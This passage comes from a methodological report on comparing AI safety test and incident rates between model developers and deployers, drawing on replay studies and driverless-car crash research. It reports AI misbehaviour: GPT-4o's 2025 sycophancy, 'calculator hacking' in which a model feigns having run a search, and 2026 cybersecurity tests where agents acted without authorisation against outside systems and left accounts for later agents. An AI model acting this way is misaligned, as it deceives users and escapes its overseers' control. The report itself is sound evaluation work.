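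It is better to test each system just before and just after its own switch. Both pairs of tests then cover the same version change, but on different dates. If the developer tightens a filter on 12 March, or new pages appear in the deployer's web searches on 20 March, the change may affect only one pair. Testing both systems again on 15 March helps to detect this. The deployer has not yet adopted the new model by then, so the model cannot have caused any change in the deployer's rate.

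Systems also change between major updates. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between that model and its successor. OpenAI changed system prompts and other parts during those periods, so the variation was not all chance. If one company's system varies this much between updates, two companies' systems are unlikely to change in parallel.

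### Running the old version again

An evaluator can sometimes recover a missing measurement, but every method leaves out part of the old served system. The methods below run roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Method | What it recovers | What it does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| **Run archived open weights** | The weights, plus the precision and serving software if somebody recorded them | The deployer's old instructions, filters, tools and routing |
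| **Call a snapshot the developer still offers** | The weights | Earlier filters, sampling code and routing around the model, and the deployer's own additions |
| **Use a host that still offers a retired version** | The weights, if the host's version name is reliable | The configurations of both the developer and the deployer |
| **Rescore stored answers** | The combined effect of every layer on the recorded requests | Answers to new requests, and the contribution of each layer |
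| **Replay logged conversations** | Realistic requests in their original context | The old system itself, the state of its tools, and how users would have replied |

Archived weights are the preferred source for a baseline because the evaluator can test them on any number of new requests and nobody can withdraw them. The deployer may be able to supply its old instructions from its code history. Filters are harder to recover, since the company that runs one may have updated it several times. The evaluator can run the archived model with no filter and again with the strictest filter the deployer might have used, which gives a range instead of a single rate.

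For closed models, an evaluator can test only the versions the developer still offers. OpenAI lists GPT-4o snapshots from August and November 2024 as available until 14 January 2027, so an evaluator in late 2026 could still test a version about two years old. Evaluators may get little notice before a version is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the end of these two snapshots three months ahead. For preview models, it may give only two weeks' notice.

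The settings for an old test can become unavailable before the model does. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, top-p or top-k, so anyone repeating an old test at temperature zero must use an earlier API version. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompt objects, in which deployers could store their instructions, to shut down on 30 November 2026. A deployer that kept no other copy could lose its old instructions while the model was still in service.

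### Claude 3 Haiku after its retirement

Other hosts set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its official endpoint on 20 April 2026. Abraham and Bucknall's figure of 143 further days on Amazon Bedrock is correct for most of the service's Regions, the areas where Amazon runs its data centres. AWS's page *Claude 3 Haiku* lists six Regions where the model was due to stay longer, until 13 November in five of them (207 days after Anthropic's retirement date) and 27 November in Canada (221 days). Google scheduled the model's shutdown on its platform for 23 August, 125 days after Anthropic's, and limited access to existing customers, according to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*.

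The gap can be longer for other developers' models. Abraham and Bucknall report that Cohere retired its March 2024 version of Command R from its own API on 15 September 2025, while Bedrock served it until 19 August 2026, 338 days longer.

An evaluator who looks for another host only after the developer has retired a model may be too late. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* explains that new customers cannot start using a model once it enters the "Legacy" state, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. In most Regions, Claude 3 Haiku entered that state on 10 March 2026, 41 days before Anthropic retired it. After that date, an evaluator without earlier access would have needed to use one of the six other Regions, where the model became Legacy in October.

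The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bedrock closed it to new customers on 8 October 2026, before Anthropic retired it on 30 November, although Bedrock lists it until 8 April 2027. An evaluator who expects to need an old version should therefore start using it on the host before it enters the Legacy state, which may be weeks before the developer retires it, and then send requests at least every two weeks.

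Bedrock's identifier for Claude 3 Haiku contains the same date as Anthropic's snapshot, 7 March 2024, which is good evidence that the weights match. But a measurement taken through Bedrock describes the model under Amazon's configuration. If the product under study ran on Anthropic's endpoint, the measurement will not reflect the filters or serving software its users had.

Once every public endpoint has closed, only the developer may be able to run the model. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models cuts researchers off from those they need for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again. Until it does, an outsider could ask Anthropic to run a test, but would have to trust the company's account of the configuration. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its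 shutdown.

### Rescoring stored answers

Unlike answers from a rebuilt copy, answers saved from the old system came from the complete system, including its instructions and filters. If a deployer kept its answers from February, an evaluator can score them today alongside new answers to the same requests. One judge should score both sets under the same instructions, because in Zhang's experiment, changing only the wording of a judge's instructions could nearly triple the measured rate of harm.

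Stored answers are also useful when nobody measured a problem at the time. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a benchmark whose creator, Sam Paech, published all the chat logs. Anyone can score those logs for behaviour that the benchmark did not measure. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's results on delusions reversed within two months. In cases like this, stored answers could show whether the model's answers changed or only the scoring.

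The main weakness is that nobody can ask the old system anything new. If only five of the February requests were about self-harm, the evaluator has only five answers on that subject. Incomplete logs can also bias the result. If a deployer's filter blocked some requests before they reached the model, and the deployer saved only the model's answers, the log would omit those blocks and make the old system look less safe than it was.

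Logs usually also lack the model's private reasoning, which a judge may need to detect deception. Williams and colleagues tested the effect of this gap by hiding the reasoning from their judge in a set of public conversations. For categories such as deceiving users, the average error of their estimates grew from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant.

### Replaying logged conversations

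Williams and colleagues developed a replay method, which they call deployment simulation, to predict how a new model would behave before its release. Their paper, published in July 2026, describes five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
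3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Judge the answers under fixed instructions, and use the share that misbehave as the forecast.
5. After the release, judge real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

To recover a baseline, an evaluator would use an old model in the second step instead of a new one. The old model and the deployer's current system would both answer conversations from the deployer's logs, and the difference between their answers would estimate the effect of the update on real customers' requests. Replay works only if the old model can still be run, whether from an archive, a snapshot or another host.

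The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three of those releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so replay worked well for telling common problems from rare ones. Individual forecasts were less exact, generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

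Replay did best when behaviour changed a lot. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, got seven right. But when GPT-5.4's rates differed from its predecessor's by less than that factor, assuming no change was more accurate than replay for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour. In the invented case, a rise from 9% or 10% to 12% would be that small, so replay might miss it or get its direction wrong.

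The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. An evaluator who compared an earlier rate estimated by replay with a current rate from live traffic could report a 21-fold increase in a model that had not changed.

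Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay set-up and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An evaluator can check for such differences by replaying the current version and comparing the replayed rate with the live rate. If the two disagree, the evaluator should compare replayed rates only with other replayed rates, so that shared errors partly cancel. The same check works for a copy rebuilt from archived weights.

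Tools also make conversations harder to replay, because web pages and files may have changed since the original. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a judge model shown a real session and its replay mistook the replay for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A deployer that did not keep such records could not replay its own agent's sessions this well.

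Outsiders without logs can use public conversations. When the researchers used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Replay with WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave worse 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

All of the evidence comes from OpenAI employees testing OpenAI models. They left out API traffic, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the published accuracy figures provide little information about products built by outside deployers.

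### Putting bounds on a missing measurement

When an earlier rate is unknown, the evaluator can still calculate which answers are possible. In the invented case, let x be the deployer's failure rate before the update, in per cent. Its extra change, in points, is

(12 − x) − (8 − 5) = 9 − x.

With no evidence about x, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the extra change lies between −91 and +9 points. This range is very wide, but it still rules out an extra deterioration of more than nine points.

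Reasonable assumptions narrow the range. If the deployer's product was no safer than the developer's before the update, x was at least 5 and the extra change is at most +4. If the deployer's product did not improve, x was at most 12 and the extra change is at least −3. The evaluator should state each assumption next to the bound that depends on it, so that a reader who rejects one assumption can still use the other bound.

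Now suppose the evaluator finds an archived copy of the old weights and the deployer's old instructions, but not the deployer's old filter. The copy fails on 10% of the requests with no filter and on 6% with the strictest filter the deployer might have used. If the real filter was between the two, the extra change lies between 9 − 10 = −1 and 9 − 6 = +3 points. The evaluator therefore cannot tell whether the deployer's product deteriorated more or less than the developer's.

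Reporting the midpoint of that range, +1, as the best estimate would be a mistake, because the evidence doesn't make an earlier rate of 8% more likely than 6% or 10%. It is more useful to report that the sign depends on whether the earlier rate was above or below 9%. The evaluator can look for evidence on that point alone, such as a record of how strict the filter was. If the evaluator compares ratios instead of percentage points, the dividing line is 7.5%, because 1.6 times 7.5% is 12%.

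These bounds leave out sampling error. If each of the four rates came from its own set of 1,000 requests, a cautious 95% range would run from about −4.5 to +6.3 points. More requests would bring that range closer to −1 and +3, but only better evidence about the old filter could narrow it further.

### The dispute over ChatGPT's drift in 2023

A recovered baseline can still mislead if the test doesn't separate what a model can do from how it tends to respond. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether certain numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Abraham and Bucknall cite the study as evidence that deployed models drift. Many readers took the drop as proof that GPT-4 had become much less capable.

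Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version was working out the answer. The model's default guess had changed, which looked like a collapse in ability because the test contained only primes.

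The programming test drew a similar criticism. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The test counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct.

Chen and colleagues later repeated the first test with a mixture of prime and other numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The critics were right about the original test, but the change in behaviour made the model less useful to anyone who relied on that instruction.

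The same update can affect two products differently, which matters for the difference-in-differences calculation. In June 2023, a deployer whose software strips formatting marks from the model's code would have noticed nothing, while one that ran the code as written would have seen most of it fail. The second deployer's product would show a large extra change even though the deployer had altered nothing. The calculation can therefore show that a deployer's product got worse by more than the developer's, but not that the deployer caused the difference.

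### Which versions the GPT-4o rollback affected

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release ran from 24 to 25 April. Late on 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about 24 hours later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

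A test of ChatGPT that week could therefore have reached the old model, the new model with its first prompt, or the new model with a revised prompt. On 29 April, the result could also have depended on whether the tester had a paid account.

It is less clear which API versions changed. Both of OpenAI's accounts, the one above and the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describe an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and do not mention the API. Willison (2025) describes the ChatGPT model as a custom version of GPT-4o. The API offered that line of models under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, and The Decoder reported that the alias still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model at the time of the update. Products that used the alias were therefore probably affected, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Products that used the dated snapshots from August or November 2024 should not have been affected.

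A deployer using a dated snapshot would have looked better than ChatGPT that week only because it had not adopted the update. A deployer using the alias may have received the flattering model without the revised system prompt, which OpenAI wrote for its own app.

OpenAI had no baseline for sycophancy either, because none of its release tests measured it. The results of its routine pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

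The rollback gave outsiders an unusual chance to recover the missing measurement. Someone who first tested ChatGPT on 26 April could have tested it again on 30 April and used the restored version as a stand-in for the one before the update. This assumes that OpenAI also restored the old system prompt, which it does not specify in its account.

The April 2025 version of GPT-4o can no longer be tested directly. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT to 13 February 2026, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* gave 16 February as the last day for the API alias. OpenAI's current list of models due for retirement includes no GPT-4o snapshot from April 2025. Measuring how sycophantic that version was would mean rescoring conversations that people saved during the few days it was in use.

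## Comparing incident rates when usage is unknown

Companies also learn about safety from incidents in ordinary use, such as a chatbot giving someone dangerous advice or an agent deleting files without being asked. These incidents involve real users and finished products, which tests can only imitate. But companies often publish incident counts without the usage data needed to turn them into rates.

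### What makes up an incident count

On average, the number of incidents a company reports is

N = E × r × q,

where E is the exposure (here, the number of sessions), r is the true rate of incidents per session, and q is the chance that the company detects an incident and reports it. An evaluator wants to compare the two companies' values of r but sees only N.

A developer may scan all its traffic for harmful answers while a deployer waits for complaints. One company may report every answer that broke its rules, and the other may report only those that hurt somebody. The true rate also depends on the users. A companion app for teenagers will have more conversations about self-harm than a tool for summarising contracts, so it may have more incidents even if it handles each conversation better.

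Suppose a developer reports 30 incidents in 10 million sessions. A deployer reports 12 incidents but does not publish its usage, which outsiders estimate to be between 1 and 6 million sessions. The developer's reported rate is 3 per million sessions, and the deployer's is between 2 (12/6) and 12 (12/1) per million.

Now suppose that the developer detects and reports 80% of its incidents and the deployer between 20% and 60%. Dividing each reported rate by that share gives an estimate of the true rate:

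| | Reported rate per million | Share detected and reported | Estimated true rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 3 | 80% | 3.75 |
| Deployer, 6 million sessions | 2 | 60% | 3.3 |
| Deployer, 6 million sessions | 2 | 20% | 10 |
| Deployer, 1 million sessions | 12 | 60% | 20 |
| Deployer, 1 million sessions | 12 | 20% | 60 |

The deployer's true rate could be anywhere from 3.3 to 60 per million. The developer's rate of 3.75 falls within that range, so either could have the higher rate. Although most of the range is above 3.75, the evaluator needs evidence about which values are likely before concluding that the deployer's rate is probably higher.

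The evaluator can still work out which missing fact would settle the question. The two rates are equal when the deployer's E × q is 12/3.75 = 3.2 million. At 60% detection, the top of the assumed range, that requires 5.3 million sessions. If the deployer disclosed fewer sessions than that, its estimated rate would be higher than the developer's throughout the range. If it disclosed 6 million, the evaluator would also need to know whether the deployer detected and reported more than 53% of its incidents.

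Chance adds further uncertainty. If incidents occur independently, a count of 12 gives a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 21 for the average count. The deployer's rate could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 105 per million.

A deployer can narrow the range of plausible detection rates by having testers stage harmful conversations and counting how many its monitoring catches. Staged incidents may be easier to notice than real ones, though, and the test does not measure how often staff find an incident and decide not to report it.

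### Allowing for a different mix of users

Even with complete reporting and known usage, a difference in users can reverse a comparison. Suppose that both companies divide their sessions into low-risk use, such as editing text, and high-risk use, such as conversations about mental health:

| | Developer: share of sessions | Developer: incidents per million | Deployer: share of sessions | Deployer: incidents per million |
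|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk use | 90% | 1 | 50% | 0.8 |
| High-risk use | 10% | 20 | 50% | 15 |
| All use | 100% | 2.9 | 100% | 7.9 |

The developer's overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9, and the deployer's is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 15 = 7.9. The deployer has a lower rate in both groups. Its overall rate is almost three times as high only because half of its sessions are high-risk, compared with a tenth of the developer's.

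Standardisation removes this effect by applying the same mix to both companies. If wₖ is the share of sessions in group k under the chosen mix and rₖ is a company's rate in that group, then

standardised rate = Σ wₖrₖ.

With the developer's mix, the deployer's rate would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.2, compared with the developer's 2.9. With the deployer's mix, the developer's rate would be 10.5, compared with the deployer's 7.9. The deployer's rate is about a quarter lower either way. If each company did better in one of the groups, the choice of mix could determine which company had the lower overall rate, so the evaluator should report the groups separately.

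A deployer may know its mix of sessions but not which group each incident came from. The evaluator can then apply the developer's rates to that mix to calculate an expected number of incidents. For 10 million sessions split evenly between two groups, with developer rates of 1 and 20 incidents per million sessions, the expected number is 5 × 1 + 5 × 20 = 105. The deployer's actual count would be 79, or 75% of the expected number.

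Both methods require the companies to define the groups in the same way, and neither removes differences within a group. If most of the deployer's high-risk users are teenagers and most of the developer's are adults, the standardised rates are still based on different kinds of people.

### How researchers compare driverless cars with human drivers

Researchers who study automated driving have worked on this problem for about a decade. Since 2021, the US road-safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not how far the vehicles drive. Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless taxis, while other companies publish little or none.

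Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used these reports to compare Waymo with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers. They merged duplicates among the 1,692 records from all companies between 2021 and 2024, which left 977 incidents. They then removed events that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about 22% of these. They needed this last step because companies had to report even slight contact, whereas people leave about half of their crashes unreported.

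IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 89 of those crashes involved Waymo vehicles, 50 Cruise's and 10 Zoox's. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a high count may only reflect a large fleet. Without the other companies' mileage, nobody can calculate whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than theirs.

Waymo's mileage did allow a comparison with people. Its vehicles had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles in the same areas, Collision Repair Mag reports. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates per million miles as 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's 68% lower. The difference varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin. But Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin. Human drivers would have about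 two crashes over that distance at their average rate across the four cities.

Leaving out minor crashes changed whether Waymo's cars or human drivers had the lower crash rate. Teoh and colleagues judged 17–19% of reports to be police-reportable in the categories that include Waymo's driverless cars. At that share, the 64 police-reportable crashes came from roughly 340 to 380 reports, or about seven reports per million miles. Someone who compared all of Waymo's reports with police records would have concluded that its cars crashed more often than people did.

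*RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations for studies that compare the crash rates of automated vehicles and human drivers. It puts the comparability of the data first, including reporting rules, driving conditions and units. Because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, the national rate of vehicles in crashes is 1.8 times the rate of crashes. A researcher who divides one company's crashed vehicles by mileage must therefore also count vehicles, rather than crashes, for human drivers.

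The checklist also recommends giving incidents per mile instead of miles per incident. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash means 25% fewer crashes per mile, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 means 50% fewer, yet both look like the same 250,000-mile improvement. Sessions per incident would be misleading in the same way for AI systems.

If a bias remains, Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers to test how much it matters or to underestimate the automated system's safety. Some of Scanlon's team worked for Waymo or Cruise, but this advice works against those companies' interests.

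Adjusting for mileage alone is not enough for a fair comparison either. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that account for exposure above plain incident reports, but notes that these studies still depend on matching places and operating conditions. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes an automated fleet that began testing in parts of San Francisco where crash rates were below the county average. After the fleet opened to the public, it drove more in busy areas, and the crash rate expected of human drivers on its routes rose to over 30% above that average. Comparing the fleet with the whole county would have made it look too safe at first and too dangerous later. A deployer that expands from office work into companionship could show a similar rise in incidents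 without any change to its system.

### Comparisons that need no exposure figure

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared types of crash instead of crash rates, so it could include companies that publish no mileage. The share of crashes that happened while turning across another vehicle's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. The ranges reflect different definitions of a reportable crash and different ways of weighting the human data.

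The share of a company's incidents that are of one type doesn't show how often that type occurs per session. In the invented case, suppose that privacy leaks were 10 of the developer's 30 incidents (a third) and 6 of the deployer's 12 (half). If the deployer had 6 million sessions to the developer's 10 million, both companies reported one leak per million sessions. A difference in shares can still suggest where to look for a weakness.

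Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which replaces mileage with a count of crashes that the driver supposedly does little to cause. If being hit from behind is mostly other people's fault, how often it happens should be proportional to distance driven. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers hit and were hit equally often.

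Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, consider the method probably unsuitable because an automated system controls all of the driving and could affect every type of crash. The IIHS results support their objection. Per mile, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human drivers' cars, so those crashes would underestimate Waymo's mileage. The error was modest in this case, though nobody could have checked that without mileage data. Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often, and dividing 0.09 by 0.60 gives a ratio of 0.15, fairly close to Jang's 0.12.

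For AI systems, the nearest equivalent might be a fault in the shared model, which should affect both companies in proportion to use. But Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected a far larger share of requests on Anthropic's own platform than on Amazon Bedrock, so counting the resulting complaints would have greatly overstated Anthropic's usage relative to Amazon's.

Jang's study also shows how reports that companies write themselves can mislead. In the field for who was driving, Waymo enters "None" for its driverless cars but Cruise entered "Remote", so a search for "None" finds 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Companies also tow driverless cars that can't resume driving, even after slight damage. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to have 10.3 times the human share. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of the driverless cars'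 reversing crashes qualified as severe.

Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify the written crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the location of the damage showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model identified only seven of these. Jang attributes this to the model adopting the operator's account of events. A model that classifies AI incidents from company summaries could make the same mistake, so an evaluator should give it the original conversations where possible.

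### What carries over to AI systems

The most useful lesson from driving research is to compare incidents that both sides would almost always record. Researchers often use airbag deployments. For an AI agent, a payment to the wrong account might serve, because the bank keeps a record even if the agent's operator notices nothing. Such events are rare, so the comparison has to cover more use. The RAVE checklist warns against assuming that serious harms will fall as much as minor ones.

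Outside records can also replace a company's own count. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo took part in the study, but claimants had their own reasons to file. Refund requests or complaints to a regulator might serve the same purpose for AI products, though users who never realise an answer was wrong will not complain.

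Other parts of the method work poorly for AI systems. A mile is the same length for every company, but a session may be one question or eight hours of coding, so an evaluator may need to count requests, users or agent actions instead. Crashes usually leave damage and another party who knows what happened, whereas a harmful conversation may leave no trace outside the company's logs. Driving researchers can also use public records of billions of miles driven by people as a baseline, but no comparable record exists for AI systems.

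The advice to underestimate safety works when a new system is compared with an established benchmark, but when two companies are compared, any assumption that counts against the deployer favours the developer. The evaluator should report the results under two sets of assumptions, one favouring each company.

### The incidents disclosed in 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI models had acted without authorisation against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their counts use different units, so ranking the three organisations by them would be meaningless. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one incident involving several models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in six test runs, out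 of 141,006 that the company reviewed. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, but AISI says these were not separate incidents and mostly came from one agent's sustained activity.

Detection differed as well. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first disclosure, and found incidents dating back to April. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. Anthropic's count would have been zero before the review, so a laboratory with no reported incidents may not have looked for them.

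OpenAI's detection was also incomplete. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report says the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the breach, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July.

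Dates in public registers can mislead too. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the entry on Anthropic's case, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July. Someone counting entries by month would therefore assign the incident to September.

AISI's report comes closest to a comparison with common exposure, because it gives the number of runs for both models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

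But the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used, so a single early event may have caused several of the nine. Some runs also had misconfigured instructions, which could have affected one model more than the other. The difference is a reason to run a controlled test, but it does not establish that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to act this way.

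### Why tests without safeguards do not give rates in ordinary use

Anthropic counted six runs in 141,006, or about 43 per million, while AISI counted 10 in 122, or about 82,000 per million. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, although Mythos 5 appears in both reports. AISI ran one difficult challenge and deliberately gave the agents internet access. Anthropic searched a large collection of runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and counted only unauthorised access to organisations' systems. Both rates depend mainly on which runs and actions each organisation chose to count.

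Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because both organisations had switched off safeguards that companies normally use with these models, and the tasks required the models to attack something. AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. Driving simulators that run predefined scenarios have a similar limit, and *TeraSim* (2025) describes them as poor at estimating real crash rates.

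To convert a test rate into a rate for ordinary use, an evaluator needs to know how often users create similar situations and how often safeguards stop the result. Suppose that one session in 100,000 resembles AISI's test and that safeguards stop 90% of unauthorised actions. AISI's 8.2% rate would then imply 0.08 incidents per million sessions. If one session in 1,000 resembled the test and safeguards stopped only half of the actions, the rate would be 41 per million, 500 times as high.

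Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. These are the companies' own judgements, and a deployer may run a model with weaker protections. The risk in ordinary use could also be higher than the test rates, because a customer's agent may have access to email, payment systems or private files that the tests did not include.

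AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but that is only weak reassurance while detection is so poor. Researchers could get a better estimate by searching random samples of ordinary sessions from the developer and the deployer, using the same detector and the same definition of an incident. If they found no incidents in 3 million independent sessions from one company, its rate would be below about one per million with 95% confidence, assuming the detector missed nothing. If the detector caught only half of all incidents, the limit would be about two per million.

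## What developers and deployers need to record and disclose

Searching past sessions for incidents, rescoring old answers, and replaying conversations work only if both the developer and the deployer kept the sessions and know which version of each system produced them. Most of the necessary records are easy to keep at the time but can't be recreated later.

No single company can keep all of these records. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, note that each organisation in an AI supply chain generally sees only the parts it manages. For example, a developer knows when it changed its own filter but not when a deployer rewrote the instructions it gives the model. One paper covered in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey for NIST by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), notes that developers don't know how customers use their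 models unless the deployer monitors that use and shares what it finds.

### The minimum record

| Item | Who holds it | What fails without it | How to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Served-system identifier:** a code for the exact combination of weights, instructions, filters and other parts that produced an answer | Each company for the layers it runs | Matching a test result to the system in use on another date | Publish the code, which need not reveal the contents |
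| **Dated changes to each layer** | The company that made the change | Separating the effect of an update from a lasting difference between companies | Publish the date and the layer; show the details only to an auditor |
| **Test items and raw answers** | Whoever ran the test | Rescoring old and new answers with the same judge | Publish harmless examples; give an auditor the rest |
| **Settings,** such as temperature, output limit and reasoning effort | The deployer, which chooses many of them, and the host, which applies them | Repeating an old test under the same conditions | Publish them with the result |
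| **Errors, blocks and cut-off answers** | The host and the deployer | Telling a refusal from an outage or a filter | Publish daily counts of each type |
| **Exposure by type of use** | Whoever runs the product | Turning incident counts into rates, or allowing for different users | Publish monthly totals for broad groups |
| **Incident definitions and counts** | Each company | Comparing one company's count with another's | Publish the full definition; remove personal details from examples |

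An identifier can be simple. Suppose a deployer's product uses model snapshot M4, version 17 of its instructions and version 6 of its filter. If the deployer stores the code M4-17-6 with each answer, an evaluator can later tell which answers came before a filter change and which came after. The developer may run its own filter, so its endpoint should return a similar code for the deployer to store.

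Companies should keep the individual answers as well as the average score. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) show how statistical models can estimate the difficulty of each test item and how much each source contributes to the variation in scores, neither of which can be worked out from a published average.

Sharing logs of real use is harder. Rao and colleagues cite warnings that the logs may contain personal data which companies cannot legally share without consent, and that contracts with business customers may prevent sharing. Removing names may not be enough, since the time and details of someone's activity can reveal who they are. Publishing totals for broader topics and longer periods protects users better but makes comparisons less precise. For example, a monthly total for "health" is safer to publish than a daily total for one rare disease, but it hides whether the deployer's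 users ask riskier health questions than the developer's. A company could instead run the evaluator's analysis on its own logs and release only the totals. The evaluator would then have to trust the company to run it correctly, or ask an auditor to watch.

### Small deployers and secret filters

Storage is rarely the main cost for a small deployer. A million text conversations of 10 kilobytes each take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Rao and colleagues list other barriers, including administrative work, computing costs and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff. Keeping users' conversations also creates a privacy risk, and a company with three employees may not be able to protect the data well.

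Hosts could automatically record the model version, settings and errors. The deployer would then need to save dated copies of its instructions, count its sessions and write down what it treats as an incident. It could keep a random sample of conversations instead of all of them. A 1% sample of a million conversations contains 10,000, which is enough to estimate how people use the product, but it would probably miss most rare incidents.

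Developers have good reason to keep a filter's rules secret, because someone who knows exactly what it blocks can reword a harmful request until it gets through. But evaluators rarely need the rules, and the date of a change is often enough to avoid comparing results from different versions. If a comparison depends on how strict an old filter was, the company can run that filter on an agreed set of requests and publish the share it blocked. Publishing dates immediately might tell attackers when to look for new weaknesses, but waiting a few weeks would make the dates less useful to them.

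### Tying a result to a system

A fixed snapshot is the simplest way to connect a test result to a model, but it depends on the developer's promise to keep the snapshot unchanged and covers only the weights.

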